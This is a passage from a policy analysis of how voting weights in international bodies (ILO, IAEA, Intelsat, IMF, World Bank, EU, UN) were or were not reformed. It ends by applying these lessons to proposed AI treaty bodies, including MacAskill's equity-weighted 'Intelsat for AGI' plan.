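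A new list could also affect the amendment, because the rule in the 1940s text counted the states that held the seats, and those states can change. If the new list kept India and Italy and added three other states that have already ratified, the amendment would meet its threshold even if the United States, China and Germany still had not ratified it. But nobody can know which states the experts would choose, and a government that had just won a permanent seat might regret having voted to abolish it.

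A guaranteed seat gives the largest economies a reason to take part in an organisation that writes rules for working conditions, and the organisation achieves little if they ignore it. This is an argument for keeping some reserved seats, but a weaker one for letting their holders decide whether the seats continue. The conference had already considered the question in 1986 and decided it by the two-thirds majority that an amendment requires.

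### Thirteen seats renewed every year

The IAEA, which writers on AI governance often propose as a model, has a 35-member Board of Governors. The General Conference, in which every state has a vote, elects 22 of them for two years, and they cannot stand again immediately. The outgoing Board designates the other 13 for one year. It names the ten states "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", then adds the most advanced state from each of eight world areas not represented among the ten.

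On paper a designated seat is the more temporary kind, because it lapses after twelve months and nobody has a right to keep it. In practice the Board has renewed nearly all of them for almost seventy years. Mayhew (2026), in *A Long and Tiresome Journey*, a history based on the Agency's archives, lists the states that held these seats at several points:

- **1957:** Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, with Australia, Brazil, India, Japan and South Africa as the most advanced in their areas.
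- **1963:** the same, except that Argentina had Brazil's place.
- **1973:** all ten from 1957, plus West Germany and Italy.
- **1984:** China joined the group.

The states that joined later got new seats, and no state had to leave to make room for them. Brazil and Argentina have shared the Latin American place. The main case of a state losing its seat came in 1977, when Egypt replaced South Africa because of apartheid. South Africa returned in the 1990s. By 1969 the American delegate was calling the designated states "de facto permanent members". Iran complained in 2015 of a "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership".

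Some of this stability is reasonable, since the United States, France and Russia are still among the most advanced nuclear countries by almost any measure. But the Statute does not define "most advanced", and the states already on the Board judge who qualifies. A group of experts tried to write criteria in the 1990s. According to the Board's chair, the criteria had a fair amount of support, but the group could not agree how to weigh them.

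### Three amendments that took effect

A change to the IAEA's Statute needs two thirds of the votes in the General Conference and then acceptance by two thirds of the member states. The 13 designated states have no special role in this and are far too few to block an amendment on their own. The members have changed the Board's composition three times.

| Adopted | Seats on the Board | In force |
|---|---|---|
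| 1961 | 23 to 25 | February 1963 |
| 1970 | 25 to 34 | June 1973 |
| 1984 | 34 to 35 | 1989 |
| 1999 | 35 to 43 | Not yet |

(Mayhew dates the third to 1990, but the IAEA's own legal office gives 1989.)

The first amendment replaced an unwritten understanding with a written guarantee of three elected seats for Africa and the Middle East. The twelve states that drafted the Statute had left three of the elected seats without a fixed area. According to South Africa, they had an understanding that two of these would go to Latin America and one to Africa and the Middle East. Not every government had accepted the understanding, and it was not binding. At the first election, in 1957, Turkey won the third seat over Morocco. African candidates lost again in 1961, at the conference that adopted the amendment, and in 1962. In the meantime the Board let Ghana and Tunisia attend without a vote, which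 some governors called second-class membership.

Until 1973 the IAEA's Board also designated two producers of nuclear raw materials each year from a list of four: Belgium, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Portugal. The second amendment abolished this privilege, raised the number of "most advanced" states from five to nine and added elected seats. Italy and 26 other states supported the text. Czechoslovakia and Poland, together with Hungary, tried to change it, though their stated complaint was that Western Europe would get too many permanent seats. They failed, and the conference adopted the text by 54 votes to 9, with 13 abstentions. The change took effect in less than three years, whereas at the ILO states with reserved seats could have held it up for decades.

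In return, the new text guaranteed Eastern Europe three elected seats, up from one. The change was also urgent for many members. Governments had just signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which requires states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspections, and those states wanted a larger say in the body that would inspect them.

The third amendment was easy because it concerned one country. When the People's Republic of China joined in 1984, the Board agreed without discussion to add a designated seat for it. China took the seat that year, five years before the amendment took effect, and has held it since.

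All three also needed fewer acceptances. The Agency had 75 members in 1963 and 103 in 1973, so the first two amendments needed about 50 and 69 acceptances. The 1999 amendment now has 70, which would have been enough in 1973.

### The expansion of 1999

African and Asian states began asking for more elected seats on the IAEA Board in 1977. Africa then had 25 of the 109 members but only 15 per cent of the Board's seats. Pakistan calculated that states in Africa, the Middle East and South Asia waited more than nine years on average for a seat, while states elsewhere waited less than six. The United States and Britain doubted that a bigger Board would work well. The General Conference asked for more consultations nearly every year, and a working group tested six ways of sharing out the seats and found that none was sufficient on its own.

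The conference finally approved an amendment on 1 October 1999. It would raise the number of designated seats from 13 to 18 and of elected seats from 22 to 25. The Board had seats for 38 per cent of the members in 1957 and has seats for 19 per cent today. The amendment would raise this to 24 per cent.

The IAEA's *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (2025) reports that 68 of the required 120 states had accepted the amendment by 12 June 2025. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to article VI, paragraph A, of the Statute* lists two more acceptances, by Niger in December 2025 and Senegal in April 2026. With 70 acceptances, the amendment needs another 50 to meet the two-thirds rule, or more if the Agency's membership has grown since June 2025.

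The IAEA's list shows 25 acceptances by the end of 2001 and 41 by the end of 2004, more than the handful Mayhew describes in the early 2000s. Only 27 more followed in the next twenty years. Meanwhile, new states kept joining the Agency, and every three new members raise the number of acceptances needed by two. In August 2007 the amendment had 47 acceptances and needed 96, leaving it 49 short. Nearly nineteen years later it had gained 23 more but was 50 short.

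| | August 2007 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptances | 47 | 70 |
| Needed | 96 | 120 |
| Still missing | 49 | 50 |

The gap closes more slowly because new members join under the old text and have to accept the amendment separately. There is also no deadline, unlike at Intelsat, so a government that intends to accept the amendment can keep putting it off. In 2005 South Korea warned that states "should not conduct themselves indefinitely as though there were no agreement". The conference has used almost the same words of encouragement ever since.

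Mayhew concludes that developing countries have pressed for a larger Board and developed countries have resisted or delayed it. This fits the debates of the 1970s and 1980s, but the acceptances since 1999 show the opposite pattern. About 40 of the 70 acceptances come from Europe, including Britain, France and Germany, and only ten from Africa. Bangladesh, Egypt, Libya, Nigeria and Pakistan proposed the first expansion in 1977, but only Libya and Pakistan have accepted the amendment that eventually resulted.

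The kind of seats added may explain part of this. Developing countries had asked mainly for elected seats, but five of the eight new seats are designated, so the elected share of the Board would fall from 63 to 58 per cent. Some of the new designated seats would go to developing regions, but probably to the same few countries each year. For a small African state, three more elected seats shared among the whole membership are only a slight improvement, so a busy parliament has little reason to give them priority.

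### The list that nobody will draw up

Even 120 acceptances would be only "a first step", according to the Agency's legal office. The Board must also adopt a list that assigns every member state to one of the eight areas, and the General Conference must confirm it. Both votes require 90 per cent of those present and voting, so four governors could block the list if all 35 voted, and 19 member states could block it in the General Conference if all 180 voted.

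The condition comes from a dispute about Israel. The areas decide among themselves whom to admit, and a state outside all of them, as Israel was, cannot stand for an elected seat. In 1998 Kuwait wrote on behalf of Arab governments that they would accept almost any reform that did not place Israel in the Middle East and South Asia area before a comprehensive peace. The first draft of the condition required two thirds. In June 1999 Slovenia, which chaired the Board, proposed 90 per cent, and added that any later change to the list would need consensus within the areas it affected. This gave the Arab states a safeguard they controlled, and the conference adopted the amendment that autumn.

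The compromise got the amendment through the vote by leaving the dispute to be settled later, under a threshold that lets a small group block a settlement. Nobody has put a list to a vote. When Mayhew asked diplomats whether a draft existed, some said that even its existence would be too politically sensitive, and others said there were several drafts.

In 2023 Kazakhstan circulated a list of 17 states without an area, including Israel. Many were small Pacific islands or Asian countries that had joined recently. That year the General Conference voted 99 to 2, with 16 abstentions, to encourage the areas to be flexible. A group of sympathetic governments suggested an area for each of the 17, with Israel in Western Europe. Another proposal would have made an area give up one turn if it left an application unanswered. Neither proposal has won much support.

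Kazakhstan had tried to join an area for more than thirty years. Shortly before the 2025 General Conference, it announced that it would run against the Philippines for a Far East seat. This threat led to negotiations on the floor of the hall, and the Far East group then admitted Kazakhstan. Twelve states still have no area, and most of them have not accepted the 1999 amendment, even though it would guarantee them one.

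Governments that have not accepted the amendment may doubt that it will ever take effect. A government gains nothing by accepting it while there is no list, and the Board has no reason to start a painful argument about the list while the amendment is 50 acceptances short. Some governments, Iran most openly, would now rather redesign the Board than complete the 1999 bargain.

### The same ten states, two different amendments

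The ten states with reserved seats at the ILO are also members of the IAEA, so we can compare how each has treated the two reforms.

| State | ILO amendment of 1986 (abolishes its seat) | IAEA amendment of 1999 (adds seats) |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Not ratified | Accepted 2007 |
| China | Not ratified | Not accepted |
| France | Not ratified | Accepted 2001 |
| Germany | Not ratified | Accepted 2001 |
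| India | Ratified | Not accepted |
| Italy | Ratified | Accepted 2002 |
| Japan | Not ratified | Accepted 2000 |
| Russia | Not ratified | Not accepted |
| United Kingdom | Not ratified | Accepted 2001 |
| United States | Not ratified | Not accepted |

Brazil, France, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom have accepted the IAEA amendment but not the ILO's. Four of them accepted the IAEA amendment within two years of the vote, so slow parliaments cannot explain why they have not accepted the older ILO amendment in forty years. The difference is that the ILO reform would end their reserved seats, while the IAEA reform leaves their position intact. India and Italy are exceptions, since both have agreed to give up a reserved seat.

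The ILO amendment would already be in force under the IAEA's two-thirds rule, but it lacks the ratifications the ILO also requires from leading states. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom have accepted the IAEA amendment, which would satisfy a requirement for five of the ten "most advanced" states, but it still lacks acceptance by two-thirds of members.

Another ILO amendment, adopted in 1997, started out in the same position as the IAEA's. It lets the conference abolish labour conventions that have outlived their purpose, but does not affect the reserved seats. An early count in the ILO's *Instrument for the Amendment of the Constitution of the International Labour Organisation* (1997) shows only 73 of the 117 ratifications then required, but these already included six of the ten privileged states, among them China and France. Enough other members gradually ratified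 the amendment for it to take effect in October 2015.

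## What separates the arrangements that ended from those that did not

The ILO's two amendments are easy to compare because they needed the same kind of ratifications. Arrangements at the other institutions differ in more than one respect, so it is harder to tell which difference mattered. In the table, the default is "new" if the changed rule would apply when nobody acted, and "old" if the existing rule would stay.

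| Arrangement | Form of promise | Default | Whose consent the change needed | Promised date | Actual date | How far votes moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEC majority voting | Sunset clause on unanimity | New | Nobody's | January 1966 | January 1966, on paper | Hardly at all |
| EU's Nice weights | Sunset clause | New | Nobody's | November 2014 | November 2014 | Germany 8% to 16% |
| Smaller EU Commission | Automatic cut with opt-out | New | Nobody's | November 2014 | Never (leaders cancelled it in 2013) | Not at all |
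| Intelsat, first weights | Interim arrangement | Old | Two thirds of members and of quotas, so the United States | January 1970 | February 1973 | United States 61% to 40% at most |
| Intelsat, later shares | Formula | New | Nobody's | Every March | Every March from 1973 | United States to 19% by 1996 |
| ESM corrections (five) | Sunset clause | New | Finance ministers', who had a duty to agree | Twelve years after joining the euro | Within weeks | 0.02 to 0.17 points each |
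| ECB rotation | Automatic, one postponement allowed | New | Nobody's | January 2009 | January 2015 | Executive Board 25% to 29% |
| IMF reform of 2010 | Ratification pending | Old | Members with 85% of votes, so the United States | October 2012 | January 2016 | China +2.4 points |
| IMF, next two reviews | Review clause | Old | Members with 85% of votes | January 2014, December 2023 | Closed February 2020, December 2023 | Not at all |
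| World Bank review of 2015 | Review clause | Old | Members with 75% of votes, and those giving up shares | 2015 | April 2018 | China +1.26 points agreed |
| World Bank reviews of 2020 and 2025 | Review clause | Old | The same | 2020, 2025 | No new shares | Not at all |
| British and French seats on the World Bank's Board | Temporary measure | New | Nobody's | First election after 2015 | Both still had a director in 2025 | Not at all |
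| UN Charter review | Review clause | Old | Two thirds of members, with all five permanent members | 1955 | No conference | Not at all |
| Security Council enlargement | Ratification pending | Old | Two thirds of members, with all five permanent members | September 1965 | August 1965 | Elected members' influence 9.5% to 16.5% |
| ILO amendment of 1986 | Ratification pending | Old | Two thirds of members, with five of the ten holding reserved seats | None | Not in force | Not at all |
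| IAEA amendment of 1970 | Ratification pending | Old | Two thirds of members | None | June 1973 | Two producers' seats abolished, more elected seats |
| IAEA amendment of 1999 | Ratification pending | Old | Two thirds of members | None | Not in force | Not at all |

The IMF figure is a quota share, and the Security Council figure is influence measured by the Banzhaf index. The ECB's capital key is left out because the ECB rarely uses it to weight votes.

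### The default

Votes moved in four of the seven rows with a new default and in five of the ten with an old one. A new default therefore made a shift only slightly more likely, but it made shifts more punctual. The Nice weights, the ESM's corrections and Intelsat's yearly shares kept to their dates to within a few weeks, and the ECB's governors began the rotation at the latest point their statute allowed. Where the old rule was the default, Intelsat and the IMF were each about three years late, and the World Bank's members took until 2018 to act on their 2015 review. The Security Council's enlargement met its deadline, but the General Assembly had set that deadline only twenty months ahead.

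If the old weights stay by default, the states waiting for votes must persuade everyone whose consent the change needs, whereas if the new weights apply by default, the states about to lose votes must do the persuading. If IMF quotas followed the formula unless members with 85 per cent of the votes decided otherwise, the United States could not use its veto to keep the old shares, and the countries that gained could defend the change with just over 15 per cent of the votes. China has 6.1 per cent, so it would need partners, but many developing countries would not join it because they lose under the present formula.

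Members can also write a balance between groups into the rules. The Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency, the World Bank's guarantee arm, uses "parity votes" to equalise power between two categories of members regardless of their capital, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *The World Bank shareholding review* (2025).

### Whether the losers could block

This explanation fits the table better. In six rows the losers had no lawful way to stop the change for good: majority voting in the EEC, the Nice weights, Intelsat's yearly shares, the ESM's corrections, the ECB's rotation and the IAEA amendment of 1970. Votes moved in all of them except the first, where France formally lost its veto but regained much of it by boycotting Council meetings.

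That result is partly true by construction, since a change nobody can stop usually happens. The eight rows where the states that stood to lose could have stopped the change, alone or together, are more informative. Votes moved in four of them, and in three of those four the powerful states kept what they valued most. The United States kept its veto at the IMF and the World Bank, and the permanent members kept theirs at the UN. Intelsat, the fourth, came closest to a real surrender of power, but the United States gave up its majority only after getting the type of satellite it wanted.

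The IAEA's 1999 amendment is still waiting to take effect because few governments would gain much from it, even though few oppose it. When the old rules stay in force by default, a reform can fail through neglect as well as through opposition.

### The cut that nobody defended

The smaller EU Commission, like the double majority, had a set date and a default size, and only a unanimous decision could stop it. But a unanimity rule protects a change only if at least one government wants to keep it, and no government preferred the smaller Commission to cancelling it.

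Governments had accepted a smaller Commission before. When the six founding states merged the executives of their three Communities in 1967, they agreed on a temporary Commission of 14. According to the CVCE, it was to shrink to nine after three years, or earlier if a treaty creating a single Community came into force. The number fell to nine in 1970, when five of the six governments gave up a commissioner but each kept at least one. The large countries lost their second commissioners in November 2004, according to Agence Europe. The two-thirds rule would have been the first reduction to leave any country without a commissioner.

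Nearly everyone lost something in 1970 too, so the prospect of a loss for everyone was not enough. Parliaments and voters would notice the 2014 loss. The opt-out came from the negotiations on the EU's failed constitution, where governments had already agreed on the two-thirds rule.

The British and French seats on the World Bank's Board may be a similar case. Both countries had a strong interest in keeping them, and extending the arrangement probably did not hurt any other shareholder enough to provoke opposition.

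### Why a promise to share power is hard to keep

If the members that stand to lose from a change in voting weights can still block it when it is due, the outcome depends on whether they keep their promise to allow it. Their reasons for keeping that promise can disappear between the signing and the date of the change, as the four-member body from the first section illustrates.

When the organisation is founded, B needs D's signature. Suppose D's membership is worth 100 to B, the ten votes are worth 30, and D will sign only if B promises to hand over the votes after ten years. B gains 70 overall, so it can make the promise in good faith. Ten years later, D has paid for its share of the organisation and relies on it. If D would now stay even with 14 votes, B would lose 30 by keeping the promise and gain nothing.

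Political scientists call this a commitment problem. A state that keeps its power can break a promise to share it, and everyone knows this when they sign. If D expects B to break its word, D may refuse to join, and B then loses the 70 as well. B is therefore better off binding itself with a sunset clause that it cannot postpone alone.

The government that makes a promise may also be out of office when it falls due. Buisseret and Bernhardt, in *Re-election and Renegotiation*, model a negotiation in which one government faces an election and its successor may not honour the deal. A deal can also stall without a change of government, as the IMF's 2010 reform did when Congress held it up while the administration that had agreed to it was still in office.

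Most of the systematic evidence on time limits comes from Koremenos, whose data set covers 234 randomly chosen agreements concluded between 1925 and 2004. One team coded the problems the states faced and another coded the terms they wrote. Koremenos reports that states faced high uncertainty about how the deal would turn out in 60 per cent of the agreements, and that these were much more likely to have an end date. In the 2005 article, Koremenos also found that end dates were more common when states were more averse to risk and less common when limiting the term was burdensome.

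*Loosening the Ties that Bind* explains the link with an earlier model in which the parties do not know at first who will gain most. A limited term lets them renegotiate once they have learned this from experience. *When Do States Renegotiate Investment Agreements?* (Haftel and Thompson 2018) likewise argues that governments reopen investment treaties after learning the legal and political consequences of their commitments.

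Learning helps less with voting weights. The World Bank's staff calculate each member's surplus or shortfall for every review, so members already have the information, and the over-represented ones mostly learn from it what they stand to lose. Review clauses suit problems that states do not yet understand, but they have a poor record when states understand the problem well and disagree about who should give way.

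### Whether either side could leave

In the example, B broke its promise because D would stay anyway. If D could leave without losing much, B would have to weigh the ten votes against losing a member.

Founders seem to see the right to withdraw as a check on members with more votes. In *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*, Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans found that 77 per cent of founding treaties with weighted votes let members withdraw, compared with 57 per cent of those with one vote per state and majority decisions, and 41 per cent of those requiring unanimity. When the IMF was founded, an adviser to the US State Department called the right to withdraw "a brake" on the large members' temptation to use their votes without restraint. Daßler and colleagues report that exit clauses do not make withdrawal more likely.

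A legal right to leave gives a member little bargaining power if it has no good alternative. Lipscy, in *Renegotiating the World Order*, compares international institutions to firms in a market. Many donors can give development aid, so dissatisfied members of the World Bank have alternatives and can make demands. A single lender with worldwide reach has an advantage in financial crises, so the IMF can resist change and still keep its members. Japan campaigned for more votes in both institutions from the early 1980s and, by Lipscy's account, got them much faster at the World Bank. Lipscy's 2015 article, *Explaining Institutional Change*, tests the same idea on the two institutions, which have many features in common.

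The reviews since 2010 do not show the same contrast. At each institution, one of the first three reviews led to a shift, and China gained more at the IMF than at the World Bank. Emerging economies have since built reserve pools and currency swaps outside the IMF without gaining votes inside it. Lipscy's theory fits other cases in the table better. The Security Council has no rival and has kept its permanent members, while Intelsat's members could leave on three months' notice and wanted their own satellites. At the ESM and the ECB, shares changed without anyone threatening to leave, because a formula or a fixed rule had replaced the bargaining the theory describes.

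Leaving can also fail as a tactic. Brazil left the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, in 1926 after its Council refused Brazil a permanent seat, and never returned. The other members had offered "semi-permanent" seats that depended on re-election, much like the renewable seats now under discussion at the UN. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, in 1984 after failing to get more say for large contributors. Lipscy dates serious reform of UNESCO to 1999, when the United States had still not rejoined.

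*In the Shadow of Intervention* (Carnegie and Clark, 2020) tested the theory directly and found no support for it. The paper collected 108 World Bank reforms from 1944 to 2018 and analysed the 67 that clearly favoured some states over others. Countries that had joined more rival development bodies were no more likely to benefit. American allies were about 2 percentage points more likely to benefit in any year, compared with a rate of about 2 per cent across all members. Countries without an American alliance were more likely to benefit when the Bank's projects there were going badly. Each step up the Bank's six-point project rating scale lowered such a country's chance of a benefit by 1.5 percentage points. Carnegie and Clark read this as a sign that the Bank makes concessions when it needs to calm discontent.

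In a draft of the article that Carnegie and Clark published in 2023 as *Reforming Global Governance*, about three quarters of the observations lacked some data. They filled the gaps by statistical estimation, and the results did not hold when they dropped the incomplete cases. Their regression table also links a benefit to having a larger share of world output than of votes. This suggests that the Bank does correct some misalignment, though their text does not mention the result.

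Zangl and colleagues argued in 2016 that reform takes both a shift in underlying power and a credible threat by the dissatisfied states. Institutions can adapt in this way without changing voting weights. Rich countries let India and Brazil into the core negotiating group of the World Trade Organization, and China helped bring about IMF checks on financial stability that treat rich and developing members more evenly.

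Threats are only one method, and Kruck (2020) adds shaming, buying off and persuasion. Brazil shamed the United States for opposing easier access to essential drugs under world trade rules, and India accepted IAEA safeguards in 2008 in return for being treated as a nuclear power. Shaming may explain the Security Council's enlargement better than threats to leave, because Moscow and Paris changed their minds without a threat from any African or Asian state.

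The members that lose votes have alternatives too. In Malis, Rosendorff and Smith's model (*The Limits of Expertise in International Organizations*, 2026), the dominant state leaves if the organisation stops serving its interests, and the other members do best by giving it a large share of the votes, but not too large. This could be why so many members put up with an American veto at the IMF. If the United States lost its veto, it might also pay less or leave, which would weaken the promise of a transfer.

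States can also get around a veto by founding a successor organisation. In 1968, sugar exporters replaced the International Sugar Council with a new body. Its treaty needed the support of countries with 60 per cent of the exporters' votes and 50 per cent of the importers', while amending the old treaty would have taken 75 per cent. Britain joined with a much smaller share of the votes, and the United States stayed out.

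### The size of the shift

Leaving the clauses aside, the size of the shift does not explain which arrangements in the table ended. The ESM's corrections fit a pattern in which small shifts went through and large ones failed, but much else does not. Germany's weight in the Council doubled, and the United States went from 61 to 19 per cent in Intelsat. In 2020 the World Bank's members would not hand out unallocated shares worth 0.3 per cent of the capital.

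The value of a vote to the state losing it matters more than the number of points lost. In the model of Malis and colleagues, the dominant state gains less from extra votes as the organisation's staff become more expert, because the other members follow the staff's advice more often. Votes in Intelsat had probably also lost some of their value to the United States by 1973.

Even a transfer of votes that nobody opposes can stall if the states that would gain are unwilling to pay for it. Druschke and Nievas (2026), in *The Global Democratic Deficit*, compiled data on contributions and votes in more than 60 international organisations since 1920. They find that, relative to GDP, one per cent of the IMF's votes costs the poorest fifth of countries about 26 times as much as the richest fifth. This helps to explain why so many developing countries did not buy the World Bank shares that members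 had agreed to give them in 2010.

### Would automatic clauses work where more is at stake?

The strongest objection to drawing lessons from the automatic clauses is that states may accept them only where they do not much mind the result. Low stakes, rather than the clauses, would then explain why those arrangements ended.

An automatic clause can appear to work when it has no effect, if governments mostly write it into low-stakes promises. For example, governments might make ten low-stakes promises to share votes and ten high-stakes ones, and keep nine in ten of the low-stakes promises and two in ten of the high-stakes ones, whatever the treaty says. If eight of the low-stakes promises and two of the high-stakes ones had the clause, governments would keep the automatic promises more than twice as often as the others, at 76 per cent against 34 per cent.

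Koremenos's research strengthens the objection. Koremenos argues that states fit treaty clauses to the problem at hand rather than copying them from a standard form, and that powerful states give themselves weighted votes when they want control. States that tailor their treaties this carefully will presumably avoid automatic expiry where it could hurt them. The great powers of 1945 would not join the UN without a veto, and they would hardly have accepted one with an end date.

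Two cases count against the objection. Poland's leaders opposed the double majority more strongly than any other government did, and it still took effect on the date set in the treaty. The United States accepted a yearly formula for Intelsat shares even though Comsat's managers already expected other countries' use to grow faster than American use, and the formula eventually took the US share far below the 40 per cent cap.

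Germany and France were probably strong enough in 2007 to get the new weights without a sunset clause, and would have preferred to have them at once. The clause probably delayed the shift, as a concession to Poland, rather than causing it. But Poland had every reason to reopen the question over the next seven years, and with a review clause instead of a fixed date, it could have blocked the change in 2014 by voting no.

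An automatic clause therefore probably does little to make an unwilling state share power. It can hold a state to a bargain it later regrets, which is the problem B and D faced. A state that foresees the regret clearly enough will not sign, and counting signed treaties cannot show how often states refuse for this reason.

### How far seventeen rows can go

The seventeen rows come from nine organisations and are not independent. The same large members appear in most of them, and five rows come from the IMF and the World Bank, which have nearly the same membership. Judging a few cases differently, such as counting the EEC's majority rule as a success because it took legal effect, would noticeably change the proportions.

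The cases are also not a random sample. *Balancing design objectives* (Blake and Payton, 2015) compiles the voting rules of 266 intergovernmental organisations. If about a fifth of these weight their votes, as in Forethought's rough survey of post-war bodies, around fifty would have weights that could change. The organisations with a large literature are mostly those where somebody complained. Few historians write about an adjustment that takes place quietly every five years, so the table may undercount automatic clauses that worked. It may also undercount organisations that broke up over their votes and left little trace.

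Vote shares are also an imperfect measure of power, though a better one than the rarity of formal votes would suggest. Under the IMF's rules, the chair is to find the "sense of the meeting" instead of holding a vote. Malis and colleagues cite an account of the Fund's practice that defines this as a position with enough votes behind it to win, so vote shares matter even when directors don't formally vote. In the EEC after 1966, by contrast, ministers could decide by majority vote but seldom did.

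The cases are most useful for disproving general rules. The planned reduction in the size of the Commission never happened, which shows that an automatic clause can fail, and the Nice weights show that a large shift can happen on time against a member's wishes. The cases don't show how much a sunset clause raises the odds that an arrangement ends. Estimating that would require a list of every promise to change votes in those 266 organisations, including the undisputed ones, and a record of what each was worth to the states that stood to lose.

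## Temporary voting weights in a treaty body for AI

No international body on AI seems to give its members weighted votes, so in this field temporary weights exist only in proposals. Most of the AI bodies that governments set up in 2025 and 2026 make no binding decisions, so they have little need to weight votes.

### What governments have set up so far

The UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in its resolution of 26 August 2025, *Круг ведения и условия создания и функционирования Независимой международной научной группы* (2025, Russian text). The Assembly approved the 40-member panel in February 2026 by a large majority, over strong objections from the United States, according to the news report *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

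On 23 November 2026, UN secretary-general António Guterres called on governments to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). If this leads to a treaty, its members will probably have one vote each. *Voting rights in treaties* (Schouten, Balasubramaniam and Love, 2024) describes this as the usual rule in treaties that governments concluded or were negotiating in 2024. The main exceptions concern regional bodies such as the EU. The World Health Organization's Pandemic Agreement of 2025 also gives each party one vote, according to the article quoted in the European Union's *Art. 25 Right to vote* (2025).

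Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. It is a declaration, so it needs no voting rule. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the declaration promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but sets no deadlines. Neither the United States nor China signed it.

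China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) comes closer to a treaty body. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. Its headquarters will be in Shanghai. Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) places it outside the UN system and lists Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Ethiopia among the founders. Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026) reports that by 9 November WAICO had 38 founding members, China had been the first to ratify, and preparations were still under way.

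The WAICO agreement contains rules for making decisions, but its text does not seem to be public. Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026) prints the Chinese legislature's decision to ratify the agreement but not the agreement itself. Xinhua's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026) reports that the members commit to sovereign equality, which suggests one vote each. It also reports a promise that membership will not put unnecessary limits on any country's AI development. Powerful states can more easily accept equal votes in an organisation that does not limit them, because they lose little when outvoted.

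### An Intelsat for AGI

In January 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill proposed a body with far greater powers and called it "Intelsat for AGI". Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* contains a summary of the proposal and a draft treaty in plain English. MacAskill defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as one or more AI systems that can do essentially every economically useful task that humans can, more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. He notes that this is a much higher bar than some others use.

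The members would develop AGI together and stop training the most advanced models on their own. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes", and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the supply of computer chips. Other countries, including China, could join by investing. MacAskill admits that such a small group of founders is unjust to most of the world's population, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to put AGI under any real international control.

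Votes would follow equity, meaning shares in the project:

| Holder | Equity | Votes? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear |
| For sale in stages to other countries, companies and individuals | 23% | Only for countries |

A country is in good standing if it has not trained very large models without permission or attacked a member. These countries would share half of the 10 per cent equally and the other half in proportion to population. Under the draft treaty, votes are proportional to equity, but the treaty also lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, and many countries in good standing would not be members. Even India would hold only about 0.9 per cent of the total if every country were in good standing, and a seat on the board of governors requires more than 1 per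 cent of the investment.

Most decisions would need a simple majority of the votes, which the United States would have on its own. Major decisions would need two thirds. In the draft treaty, these include choosing the company that builds the AI, limiting the values and aims its developers give it, deploying it, and amending the treaty.

MacAskill (2026) defends the 52 per cent in *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, a footnoted version of the same text. He assumes that the plan needs the United States and that the United States would not accept less. He says he has become more hesitant about any such project since first writing the note. He now thinks it more likely that a sudden acceleration driven by software alone would be fairly muted, and that ordinary commercial incentives would solve the problem of making AI do what people intend.

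### Counting the votes

The United States has 52 per cent of the equity, so the others cannot reach two thirds without it. It can therefore block any amendment, including one that would reduce its own votes. The draft also treats enforcement of the agreement as a major decision, so the United States can block enforcement, including against itself.

If all the equity carries votes, the United States needs another 14.7 percentage points to pass a major decision. The eight other founders have 15 points between them, so the nine founders together have 67 per cent, just over two thirds, and could pass any major decision without the rest of the world.

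This changes if some of the equity carries no votes. Companies may buy shares and receive profits but may not vote. Suppose companies bought the whole 23 per cent and those shares dropped out of the count. The American share of the votes would then be

$$\frac{52}{52 + 15 + 10} = \frac{52}{77} = 67.5\%$$

This is more than two thirds, so the United States could make every major decision alone, including amending the treaty. The plan is to sell the 23 per cent in stages to pay for successive training runs, so if unsold shares did not count, the United States would also have this power from the first day. It could then make the earliest decisions, which may be the most important, without allied support.

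| Who holds the 23% for sale | Do countries in good standing vote? | US share of votes | Extra votes the US needs for two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries only | Yes | 52.0% | 14.7 |
| Countries only | No | 57.8% | 8.0 |
| Countries 10, companies 13 | Yes | 59.8% | 6.0 |
| Companies only, or nobody yet | Yes | 67.5% | None |
| Companies only, or nobody yet | No | 77.6% | None |

The last column is in percentage points of equity. If the countries in good standing vote, other countries must buy more than one of the 23 points to bring the United States below two thirds. MacAskill wants companies to invest because this raises more capital and makes the plan more attractive to the private sector, but under this way of counting, the more companies invest, the fewer allies the United States has to persuade.

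The drafters could prevent this with one sentence requiring approval by two thirds of all equity, whether or not it carries votes. A major decision would then need 66.7 of the 77 points held by countries, so the eight other founders could block it together. The countries in good standing, with 10 points, could not quite block it.

The summary includes another safeguard that the draft treaty leaves out, which is that a major decision would also need the agreement of two thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine. Even with the support of the other Five Eyes countries, the United States would need at least one of the four chip countries, much as it needed a few European votes on major matters in Intelsat's early years. The four chip countries could block a decision by voting together.

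If the treaty included this condition, it would matter much less whether companies bought all the equity for sale. But the condition protects only the founders, and it makes later change harder. Even if the United States agreed to give votes to India and Brazil, four of the smaller founders could refuse, and they would have a reason to, since the newcomers would dilute their influence too.

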